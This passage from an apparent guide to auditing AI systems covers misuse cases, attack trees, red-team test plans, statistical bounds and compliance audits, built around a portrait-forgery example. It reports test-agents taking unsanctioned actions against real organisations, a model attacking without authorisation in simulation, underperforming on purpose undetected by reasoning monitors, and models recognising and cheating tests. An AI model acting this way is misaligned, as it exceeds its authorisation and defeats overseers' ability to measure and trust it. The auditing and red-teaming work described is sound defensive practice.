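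Neither paper tested its method on a problem much like the forger's. The worked examples are mostly attacks, such as stealing a password or card details, and Sindre and Opdahl had tried their approach only on small examples. Their description of a misuse case as a function that the system should not allow doesn't quite fit the forger, because the retouching service should allow each of his edits and the company wants to prevent only the whole sequence. But the definitions fit him well, and a written misuse case can describe a sequence.

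Sindre and Opdahl's template has many fields. The table below adapts some of them to the forger.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Forge an identity photograph |
| Misuser | A beginner with an ordinary account, €100 and a free weekend, who wants an identity card in another person's name |
| Precondition | Customers can edit a finished portrait again |
| Assumption | The issuing office accepts photographs that applicants supply |
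| Basic path | He opens an account, uploads a portrait, changes the face in small steps, downloads the result and applies for the card |
| Ordinary functions used | Reshaping faces; replacing backgrounds; downloading |
| Points where someone could stop him | Account checks; a comparison with the first upload; the issuing office's own checks |
| Worst outcome | He opens a bank account in the other person's name |
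| People harmed | The person whose name he uses; the bank |
| Wanted guarantee | The service does not return a portrait that shows a different person from the one in the first upload |

The assumptions matter because the misuse fails if any of them is false. For example, the forger's picture would be useless if issuing offices took all the photographs themselves. The retouching company cannot make them do so, but an auditor can give the misuse less attention in countries where offices are known to do so.

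The last field records what the company wants to prevent but not how to prevent it. Sindre and Opdahl treat the "what" as a requirement and the "how" as a design decision. The distinction is also useful in an audit, because if the criterion were "the service runs a face-comparison program", the company could meet it with a program that didn't work.

A misuse case can also change the estimated cost of a function. Suppose that reshaping faces earns the retouching company €20,000 a year and reliable protection against forgery would cost €50,000. Sindre and Opdahl would advise the company to count the protection as part of the function's cost and to consider dropping the function. Microsoft gives similar advice about features that a company cannot defend without unacceptable harm.

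### Attack trees

A misuse case usually describes one main sequence of events. To compare several routes to the same goal, analysts use an attack tree. Schneier (1999) explains the method in *Attack Trees* using the example of a safe. The goal, opening the safe, goes at the top. The next level lists ways to do this, such as picking the lock, cutting the safe open or learning the combination, and the level below that lists ways to do each of those.

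Branches meet at nodes. An attacker needs only one of the branches at an OR node, but all of them at an AND node. Overhearing the combination is an AND node, because a thief has to listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the numbers.

To find the cheapest attack, the analyst estimates the cost of each step at the bottom of the tree and works upwards. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch, and an AND node takes the sum of its branches. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Suppose the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000. The cheapest such attack then rises only to $60,000, because the thief can hire thugs to threaten the person instead.

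Analysts can calculate the chance of success in the same way. If each branch *i* succeeds with probability pᵢ, the branches are independent and the attacker tries all of them, then:

- at an OR node, the probability of success is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ);
- at an AND node, it is ∏pᵢ.

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together for every branch". The OR formula works out the chance that every branch fails and subtracts it from 1.

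Here is a small tree for the forger, again with invented figures. The costs include his time.

| Step | Cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal: obtain an identity card with the forged photograph** (AND: steps 1, 2 and 3) | €45 | 11.5% |
| 1. Open an account | €10 | 90% |
| 2. Get the altered face past the service's checks (OR: 2a or 2b) | €5 | 64% |
| 2a. Make one large edit | €5 | 10% |
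| 2b. Make many small edits | €40 | 60% |
| 3. Have the issuing office accept the picture | €30 | 20% |

At step 2, the cheaper branch costs €5. The chance that at least one branch works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.4) = 0.64. At the top, the costs add up to €45, and the chance is 0.9 × 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.115.

The €45 in the top row buys the plan with one large edit, which works only 1.8% of the time, not the 11.5% shown in the same row. The plan with small edits costs €80 and works 10.8% of the time. If the forger paid the full cost for every attempt, a successful forgery would cost him on average about €2,500 with the large edit and €740 with the small ones. A sensible forger would choose the small edits, so an auditor who looked only at the cheapest branch would study the wrong plan.

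The 11.5% also assumes that he tries both kinds of edit. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021), a survey of methods that combine safety and security, notes that attack trees usually take the highest probability at an OR node. That gives 10.8% here, which is the right figure for someone who tries only the route most likely to succeed. Trying extra steps raises the chance of success but also costs more, as *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) points out. The auditor should therefore choose the formula to match the adversary's budget.

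The tree can also show which safeguards are worth having. If the retouching company blocked every large edit, the chance at the top of the tree would fall only from 11.5% to 10.8%. If it compared each portrait with the first upload, and this cut the success rate of small edits from 60% to 15%, the chance would fall to 4.2%.

### When the steps are not independent

The two probability formulas assume that success at one step is independent of success at another. This assumption is often false for AI systems, and the resulting error can be large.

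Suppose the retouching service has one filter that misses 10% of requests for nude images, and a second that misses 10% of finished nude pictures. If the misses are independent, only 1% of requests get past both. But if the company built both filters from the same examples, they may miss the same cases. In the worst case, 10% get through. An auditor should therefore test the filters together, or measure how often the second one fails on cases the first one missed. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an attack is correct, even when the steps are dependent, if each probability is estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded.

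At OR nodes, such dependence has the opposite effect. If small edits work on every portrait for which a large edit works, a forger who tries both succeeds 60% of the time, not 64%, because the large edit never works where small edits fail.

Independence also fails when two branches share a step. Suppose two routes both need an account, the forger has a 50% chance of opening one, and both routes are otherwise certain to work. Each route then has a 50% chance, and the OR formula gives 75%. The true answer is 50%, because both routes fail without an account. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* relies on branches sharing no basic steps when it calculates a tree this way. The tree above avoids the problem because the account appears only once, outside the OR node. For more interconnected models, *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) treats simple multiplication as an approximation and uses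 the joint probabilities of related events to get exact results.

### Methods made for AI

General methods like these don't describe how people attack or misuse AI, so several organisations have published catalogues and guidelines that do.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of tactics and techniques for attacking AI systems. An auditor can use such a catalogue to check whether a company's threat model omits a known attack, but it is less useful for misuse that doesn't involve attacking the system. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, judge that ATLAS covers AI security but not "content safety", meaning harmful material in a system's inputs or outputs. Their comparison calls for some caution because they work for Cisco, which sells security products, and they give Cisco's own framework full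 marks on all seven dimensions.

Cisco's framework lists 19 attackers' objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. A separate list has 25 categories of harmful content, including harassment, sexual exploitation and scams. Chang and colleagues recommend testing combinations of the two, for example whether various jailbreaks can make a system produce each kind of harmful content. This connects the attack to the harm, which STRIDE does not do. But 40 techniques and 25 categories make 1,000 pairs to test, most of them irrelevant to a retouching website, so the auditor still has to start from a list of likely misuses.

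The forger is also hard to cover with any list of harmful content, because his finished picture is a plain portrait against a grey background. The harm lies in whose name he attaches to it, so nobody could tell from the picture alone that it was harmful. A filter that looks for the 25 categories would probably let it pass, and a test built on those categories might not include it.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) gives the most detailed guidance on misuse itself. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The guidelines call a break-in "unauthorised access" and misuse of legitimate access, such as the forger's, "unauthorised use".

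NIST recommends that developers first predict what a model will be able to do by studying similar models already in use. They then write "threat profiles", each of which identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks needed to cause harm, how the model helps with each task, and the harm itself. Finally, they estimate the likelihood and impact of each profile, taking into account the other tools the person could use.

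The chain of tasks is probably the most useful addition for an auditor. The forger has to obtain somebody's personal details, alter a photograph, get a card issued and open a bank account. The retouching service helps only with the photograph. A better image model may change the number of successful frauds a lot if altering the photograph used to be the hardest part, but hardly at all if the personal details are very hard to get.

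NIST also suggests keeping a record of how the profiles were chosen and, where possible, a comparison of earlier predictions with what happened later. An auditor should ask for both. A company that predicted no forgery last year and then received eight complaints about it has a poor threat model, even if the document is thorough.

The guidelines have two limits as audit criteria. First, they leave out smaller, specialised models, though NIST acknowledges that people can misuse these too. The retouching company could use the method but could hardly claim that the guidelines cover it. Second, they are voluntary and in draft. NIST released this second version in January 2025 and invited comments until 15 March, according to *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. An auditor who takes criteria from them should state which version and check whether NIST has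 replaced or withdrawn it.

### Whether threat models can measure safety

Some safety engineers think that threat modelling comes from the wrong discipline. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes safety engineers, who try to prevent a system from harming its surroundings, from security engineers, who try to protect the system from hostile people or conditions around it. Khlaaf argues that threat modelling is not suited to measuring the hazards that an AI system poses to others, because it was designed for security. She also objects that the usual threat scores are subjective.

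The forger example shows that Khlaaf is right about STRIDE. Her argument is weaker against misuse cases and NIST's threat profiles, which begin with harm to people. But even these require a misuser, and some harm occurs without one. Suppose the retouching model lightens dark skin whenever a customer asks for "better lighting". This would harm many customers without anyone intending it, and an auditor who listed only adversaries would miss it.

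Khlaaf would keep threat models. She accepts that they can prevent attacks that lead to harm, and that their results can feed into a wider safety assessment. One hazard in such an assessment would be that a customer receives a picture of the wrong person. The forger could cause this, and so could a fault that mixed up two customers' files. The threat model would supply the analysis of the forger.

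This seems a reasonable division of labour, but safety methods do not solve the measurement problem either. Khlaaf's paper does not cover how to estimate likelihood, and it describes the probability of failure in AI systems as an open problem. Deliberate misuse makes the problem harder. A company might find that one ordinary edit in 10,000 changes a face too much, but that rate would barely help it predict what the forger can do, because he looks for the edits that work and repeats them.

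Khlaaf proposes assessing a system within a defined "operational design domain", an idea from self-driving cars. Engineers might show that a car is safe on motorways in clear weather without claiming anything about city streets in snow. For a general-purpose AI model, this means a separate assessment for each application, which makes the work manageable. The approach helps less with malicious use, since a malicious user has no reason to stay within the conditions the provider had in mind.

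Safety and security can also conflict. Kolb and colleagues give the example of a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. If the retouching service kept original photographs for a year instead of thirty days, it could investigate abuse reports more easily, but a thief could also steal many more pictures. In a search covering work up to 2020, Kolb and colleagues examined 14 methods for modelling safety and security together. They found that none introduced new ways to represent how the two interact, and concluded that the interaction was still poorly understood. An auditor who recommends a safeguard against misuse should therefore return to the diagram and check how the safeguard affects the risk of theft.

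### Choosing what to test

The finished threat model usually contains more routes to harm than an auditor can test. Microsoft advises teams to set priorities by impact and to use likelihood only to decide how to respond. It argues that rare events become common at a very large scale. If people make two billion requests a day, something that happens once in a million requests happens 2,000 times a day. The retouching service handles perhaps 5,000 edits a day, so the same event would occur about twice a year. A small company can reasonably give likelihood more weight when choosing what to test, although a severe misuse may still deserve a test if the test takes little effort.

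The tree also helps an auditor choose what to test, because some estimates affect the result more than others. If the real chance of success with small edits were 30% instead of 60%, the forger's overall chance would be 6.7%, and if it were 90%, the overall chance would be 16.4%. Changing the chance of success with one large edit from zero to 20% would only increase the overall chance from 10.8% to 12.2%. An auditor who has time for one experiment should therefore test the small edits.

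Some abuse cases don't need an experiment. McDermott and Fox describe "refuting" an abuse case by showing that the adversary could not carry it out, and they accept arguments about the design as well as tests. A refutation may hold for one adversary and fail for another. In their example, a short encryption key would defeat the Script Kiddie but not the Nazgul. Where a test is necessary, they suggest a team with the same skills and resources as the adversary. For the misuse case above, that means a beginner with €100 and a weekend rather than a professional retoucher.

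Auditors cannot test other steps properly. NIST warns that realistically imitating a malicious user can be dangerous or unethical, and nobody should apply for a false identity card to complete an audit. The testers can use volunteers' photographs to measure how often the service returns a portrait of a different person, but they should go no further. The estimate of a 20% chance that an issuing office accepts the picture has to come from the offices or the police. If neither will provide a figure, the auditor should report the result for the service alone and leave the top of the tree blank.

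## Scoping and running red-team tests

After using the threat model to choose which routes to harm to test, the auditor has to decide who will play the adversary, which version of the system they will attack, how long they will have, and what will count as success. These decisions go into a test plan, which the auditor and the company should agree on before testing starts.

A written plan matters partly because people in AI use "red teaming" to mean many different techniques. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) notes this problem and asks NIST to distinguish the techniques. One company might hire two students for an afternoon and another might hire ten specialists for six months, and both could truthfully say they had red-teamed their product.

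### From threat model to test plan

At the portrait-retouching service, the most useful experiment is to find out how often a beginner can turn a portrait of one person into a portrait of another by making many small edits. The threat model assumed 60%, which was a guess. A plan for testing it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | A copy of the site as it stood on 1 June, with the same image model, filters and settings |
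| Adversary | A beginner with an ordinary account, €100 and a free weekend |
| Testers | Ten people with no experience of retouching |
| Tools | A browser and free editing software |
| Languages and people | Requests in the site's four languages; portraits of adult volunteers of different ages, sexes and skin colours |
| Safeguards | All on, including account closures |
| Success | Two examiners, working separately, judge that the result shows a different person and looks like an unedited photograph |
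| Number of trials | 100, ten for each tester |
| Stopping rules | Stop after 100 trials; stop at once if a tester sees a real customer's data |
| Harmful output | Keep pictures in an encrypted folder that three named people can open; delete them 30 days after the final report |

The version of the system tested matters because the company may change a filter the next day, and the results then describe a system that no longer exists. In *AI Red Teaming Methodology*, the handbook of the security company Hacken, Ajayi asks testers to record the versions of the model and its instructions, the settings, the number of runs and the success rate, so that others can repeat the test.

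The meaning of a test result depends on the adversary's skill and budget. If a professional retoucher succeeds, that is weak evidence that beginners could do the same, but if a professional fails, beginners probably will too. For misuse that could be catastrophic, Ee and colleagues recommend simulating adversaries who are persistent, highly motivated and well funded. When the tester is a program, its budget includes computing power, and a low limit can make a dangerous system look safe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that raising the usual limit changes how capable a model appears to be, according to AISI's summary.

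Testers have to define success before they see any results, or they may be tempted to count or ignore near misses depending on whether they want a high or low number. Ajayi also warns against inferring harm from a model's words alone. If the service replies "Here is your new face", the examiners still have to look at the picture. They should also judge some portraits in which a tester changed only the brightness. If they say that these show a different person too, their way of judging is flawed and the other results are unreliable. Ajayi calls such comparisons negative controls.

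With a hundred trials, an auditor could estimate a success rate of 60% to within about ten percentage points. That is precise enough, because the auditor mainly needs to know whether the rate is nearer 30%, 60% or 90%.

The stopping rule also prevents selective reporting from skewing the results. Suppose a filter lets through 1% of requests for nude pictures. A batch of 300 requests then has a 5% chance of producing no successes. If the company runs five such batches and reports only the best one, its chance of having a clean batch rises to 22%. Testers can leave the number of trials open, as long as they fix the stopping rule in advance. AISI has published a tool that continues testing where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

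The plan needs its last row because a successful test produces the same material the audit is meant to prevent. Ajayi asks testers to collect as little personal data as possible and to send no client's data to an outside service without explicit permission. This rules out having a public chatbot judge the pictures in the retouching service's test, although that would be convenient.

### Keeping a test within its limits

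Limits are harder to enforce when the tester is an AI agent, a program that uses software tools to pursue a task with little supervision. In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well agents could carry out cyberattacks, and had given them open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The legal news service Out-Law reported that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. According to OpenAI, whose models were among those involved, security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

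AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had resumed most of its work, with tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how it designs them (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

A test can also avoid the internet altogether. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, AISI tested whether the model would make unauthorised attacks, using other AI models to simulate everything it acted on. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked without authorisation more often than two earlier OpenAI models, but no real computer was affected. However, a model might behave differently if it detected that the scenario was simulated.

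The retouching company needs only a simple version of these precautions. Its testers should work on a separate copy of the site that holds no customers' pictures. If they use an agent to open accounts and submit portraits, they should list the actions it may not take, such as emailing the support staff, and block them.

### Four kinds of test

The plan above tests one thing, and an auditor usually needs several tests that answer different questions.

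A capability test measures what the system can do with its safeguards switched off, because a filter that blocks a request also hides whether the model could have fulfilled it. AISI gave this reason for turning off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers, the programs that detect and block forbidden cyber activity. At the retouching service, testers would run the image model without its filters on portraits of consenting adults and count how many convincing nudes it produced. A high count would show only that the filters are needed, not that ordinary customers could produce such images, since customers cannot switch the filters off.

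With the safeguards on, testers can measure how often they stop someone who is trying to misuse the system. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts in OpenAI's own set of tricks for getting forbidden help with cyberattacks, and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59% of the same set. The share of attackers who would fail may differ from these refusal rates, because attackers choose their own requests and can try more than once.

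Other tests attack the software around the model, such as the accounts, the payment page and the photo store. Ajayi warns testers not to assume that a control in one part of a system protects another. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, showed why in July 2025, when it tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two weaknesses in the software and at first thought that nobody could exploit them. It then combined them with an attack on the AI model. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer that the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. At the retouching service, testers would, for example, try to return with a new email address after the company has closed their account.

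None of these tests shows whether the system makes people better at doing harm. To find out, testers need to compare people who have the system with similar people who do not. Such trials are slow and expensive, and there are few good ones.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. The trial tested whether large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, help beginners with laboratory work needed to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. Models had been scoring better than experts on written biology tests, but those tests don't measure whether a beginner can keep cells alive in a dish.

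The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no LLMs. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using LLMs, then worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy. They received goals but no instructions. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

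The main measure, registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. This difference is well within what chance would produce (P = 0.759).

Other measures favoured the LLM group. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with LLMs and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025). The LLM group also finished the cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people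 had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The trial is fairly good evidence that LLMs did not have a huge effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers chose the number of participants expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

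The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the laboratory was already equipped, nobody had to obtain materials, and the researchers simplified some steps. But participants could not study outside the sessions, which made it harder, and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have examined one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Hong and colleagues say their results should not be used to estimate the worst case.

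The main reason not to apply the result today is that the models are outdated. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available to them only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. AI companies have since replaced all of these models with far more capable ones. The trial is now more useful as a design to copy than as evidence of what current systems can do.

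A trial for the retouching service would be much cheaper. Volunteers would try to turn one consenting adult's portrait into another's, half using the service and half using ordinary editing software. The number of volunteers needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. If 2% of beginners succeed with ordinary software and 50% with the service, 20 people in each group would almost certainly reveal the difference. If 60% of skilled forgers succeed without the service and 65% with it, the auditor would need nearly 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which few auditors could afford.

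### What a clean result allows

Suppose the company improves its filters, and testers then make 300 requests for nude pictures of consenting adults. All 300 fail. The observed success rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher.

If each request has the same probability *p* of succeeding and the requests are independent, the probability that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%:

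(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were above 1%, a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5% of the time. The true rate may well be lower, but 300 trials can't show that.

An attack that rarely works on a single attempt can become likely to work when someone repeats it. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, this is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any success in 100 attempts is at most 5%, testers would need about 5,800 trials with no successes.

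The bound also gets weaker when the auditor divides the results. If the 300 requests were spread equally over the site's four languages, each language had only 75 requests and a bound of 4%, so a filter that fails regularly in one language could pass the test.

### Attackers who adapt

Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts don't affect each other. Real attackers break these assumptions, mostly in ways that make a test that finds no successful attacks less reassuring.

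People learn from failure, so their chance of success can rise with each attempt. Suppose a user's first request has a 1% chance of succeeding, and each refusal teaches him enough to add a tenth of a percentage point to the next. After 30 attempts, he has about a 53% chance of having succeeded at least once, compared with 26% if the chance had stayed at 1%. An average of 1% could also mean either that every request succeeds one time in a hundred, or that one wording in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. In the second case, the first person to find that wording can use it on any portrait and post it for others. Testers can't tell these cases apart from the average alone, so they should repeat any successful request and report how often it succeeds again.

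The testers' own trials may not be independent either. If they made the 300 requests with only ten portraits, and the outcome depends mostly on the portrait, they have closer to ten independent trials than 300. The upper bound for ten clean trials is 26%.

Some safeguards help the company by limiting how many attempts an attacker can afford. Suppose the service closes an account after five refused requests and a new account costs €10 to open. Someone with €100 can make 50 attempts. If each attempt has a fixed 1% chance of success, they have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, and 100 attempts would cost €200. OpenAI made a similar point about AISI's tests of its safeguards against biological misuse. Towards the end of that work, finding a method that evaded all the safeguards took so many flagged attempts that OpenAI would probably have banned a real user first.

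The cost of a successful attack is often a better measure than a success rate, because an auditor can compare it directly with the budget in a threat model. The research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models, under identical conditions, into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the testers could not jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Newer models have since replaced most of these, and other attackers might have found weaknesses that these testers missed.

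Inviting many people to invent attacks is another way to allow for adaptation. CAISI, AISI, the company Gray Swan and several AI developers studied data from a large public contest that did this. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes such contests as a unique way to assess how systems hold up under attack. A small retouching company probably can't attract a crowd, but it can give its testers several days and let them change their approach as they go.

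### Automated tests and grading errors

Programs can try far more requests than people can. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many forbidden requests. Automated tests are also easy to repeat, so a company can check after every update that the weaknesses it has fixed have not come back, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra.

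Automated red-team tests can produce too many results for people to read, so another program usually grades them. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI ran automated tests in several languages, including conversations with many turns, and used language models to judge whether each answer was unsafe. Graders make mistakes, and when harmful results are rare, even a small error rate can distort the count of harmful results.

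Suppose the retouching service produces 10,000 test pictures, of which 50 are nudes. The grader recognises 90% of the nudes and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless pictures. It flags 45 nudes and 199 harmless pictures, a total of 244. The report would then give a failure rate of 2.4%, almost five times the true 0.5%. If the auditor knows the grader's error rates, the correction is simple:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

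Here that is (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.005, or 0.5%. To estimate the error rates, people have to grade a random sample of the pictures by hand, including some that the program passed.

Missed successes are more dangerous, because they can produce a falsely clean result. If the grader recognises only 60% of nudes, 300 trials with no flags give an upper bound on the success rate of about 1.7% instead of 1%. Ajayi treats the output of automated scanners as a list of candidates until a person confirms that each problem is real and repeatable. This removes false alarms but doesn't find the successes that the scanner missed.

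### Refusing legitimate customers

An auditor has to measure how often a service's safeguards refuse legitimate requests, which is usually called over-refusal. Otherwise, a service that refused every request would pass the safeguard tests even though nobody could use it.

Even a low rate of wrongful refusals can affect many people. Suppose 10 of the retouching service's 5,000 daily requests are for nudes. A filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly refuses 1% of the other requests would correctly refuse nine or ten requests a day and wrongly refuse about 50.

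Harmless requests chosen at random make this test too easy, since few filters would refuse a request for a grey background. Legitimate requests that resemble misuse are more informative, such as those from a bride in a strapless dress, a swimmer who wants a portrait at the pool or a woman who wants the scar on her chest left as it is. For the safeguard against forgery, testers can include a request from a customer who has recently lost a lot of weight and wants an old portrait edited to match. Testers should also compare results across groups of customers. If the filter was trained mostly on pictures of light-skinned people, it might mistake brown clothing for bare skin, or refuse darker-skinned customers more often for other reasons.

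OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra improved both at handling unsafe requests safely and at avoiding unnecessary refusals of harmless ones. The overview gives no figures for either, so a customer can't tell how many legitimate requests Astra still refuses. An audit report should give the rates of unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals for the same version and settings. Otherwise a company could tighten its filter for the safety test and relax it for the refusal test.

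Over-refusal also creates security risks. If a system refuses to edit a wedding photographer's pictures, he may move to a service with no filters, or complain until the company weakens the filter for everyone.

### Models that recognise a test

Test results are useful only if the system behaves the same way in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. It also placed an agent in a closed test environment, and despite precautions the agent worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of the people running it.

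A model could also do badly on a capability test on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to underperform on a test, could do so without being caught by the programs that monitor its reasoning. Astra behaved better overall than its predecessor in OpenAI's other tests. Still, a low score is now weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than it was when models could not do this.

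A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass 5,800 trials and still misbehave outside testing, so running more trials doesn't solve the problem. Making tests resemble ordinary use helps more, as does comparing the results with records of what the system does for real customers.

The retouching service's image model receives only a picture and an instruction, so it is unlikely to detect a test, but the company's staff might. If 20 new accounts appear on the same morning from the auditor's office, the company may watch them more closely than other accounts, perhaps without intending to cheat. Testers who want to know how quickly the company notices abuse should open their accounts on different days and from different places, with permission from a manager who does not tell the abuse team.

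### Whether red teaming is for show

A company can get good publicity by announcing thousands of hours of expert red teaming without disclosing what the experts found or whether anything changed. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits more generally could turn into a "checkbox exercise". Their concern is reasonable, because hours measure only effort, and a company can spend many of them on tests it expects to pass.

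Some red-team tests have led to changes before release. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI recruited 16 researchers with relevant doctorates, who submitted 110 attempted attacks. VentureBeat reported that 16 of the attacks exceeded the company's risk thresholds and that engineers made fixes before launch.

Government testers have had similar effects. AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with the teams meeting roughly once a week. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, which led to changes in the product, policy enforcement and classifier training. AISI tested prototypes and OpenAI strengthened them before the next round, so some of this work came before release. However, OpenAI doesn't date each fix, and CAISI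 found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent when people were already using it. OpenAI fixed both within one business day.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI and AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One of their discoveries led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack.

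Tests have also affected decisions about release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted on a result that was inconvenient for them, but they may have been overcautious, since a trial by Hong and colleagues later found no large benefit to novices from models of that period.

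These accounts come mostly from the companies and their government partners, who have reasons to report successes. They are less likely to publicize a collaboration that found nothing or whose findings the company ignored. The examples therefore refute the claim that red teaming is always for show, but we can't tell from them how often it is.

The testing is also voluntary, so a company can withhold a model it expects to do badly. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). According to reports later that month, AISI would not get access to new models from either Anthropic or OpenAI (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Cooperation did not stop entirely, since AISI published results for OpenAI's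 GPT-6.2 Astra in December.

An auditor who suspects that a company's red teaming is for show can ask for dates. At the retouching company, the auditor would ask when a tester first reported that small edits could change a face, when a developer changed the software in response, and when the feature went on sale. If the feature went on sale before the developer changed the software, the auditor should ask who knew about the report and why they went ahead.

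## Auditing controls against a compliance standard

A compliance-driven audit checks whether a company has the controls that a law, standard or certification scheme requires, and whether its staff use them. Red-team tests instead measure what people can make a system do. Business customers often want evidence of compliance before they sign a contract. If the portrait-retouching company hopes to sell its service to a large recruitment agency, it may need a certificate before it needs a red-team report.

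### From criteria to findings

The criteria come mostly from the text of the scheme, and the company's own policies fill in what the scheme leaves open. For example, a scheme may require a company to handle abuse reports but set no deadline. If the retouching company's policy promises a decision within 48 hours, the auditor can hold the company to that deadline.

A statement of scope then defines which products, teams and dates the audit covers. For the retouching service, it might read "the retouching website, including its image model, filters, account system, photo store and support desk, from 1 January to 30 June". The company could leave out the support desk, and many customers would not notice when reading the certificate. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to check which model versions, tools and data flows an audit covered, because a vaguely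 worded scope usually leaves out what the buyer uses.

Next, the auditor requests evidence, such as policies, filter settings, lists of staff with access to the photo store, and the log of abuse reports. The *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describe the usual order of work for checking how a company develops its models. The auditor interviews the people responsible, reads the policies, obtains a complete list of the models built during the audit period, and checks a sample to see whether staff followed the policies each time.

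Under the guidelines, the auditor should also compare the list with other records, such as logs of training jobs. This step is easy to skip but important, because if a company leaves its worst-tested model off the list, no sample from the list will include it.

Auditors compare the evidence with each criterion and record a finding of conformity or nonconformity. Those who certify companies to ISO standards also grade each nonconformity as major or minor. A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the company's system of controls can work as intended, as when nobody has opened an abuse report for two months, and minor if it is an isolated lapse.

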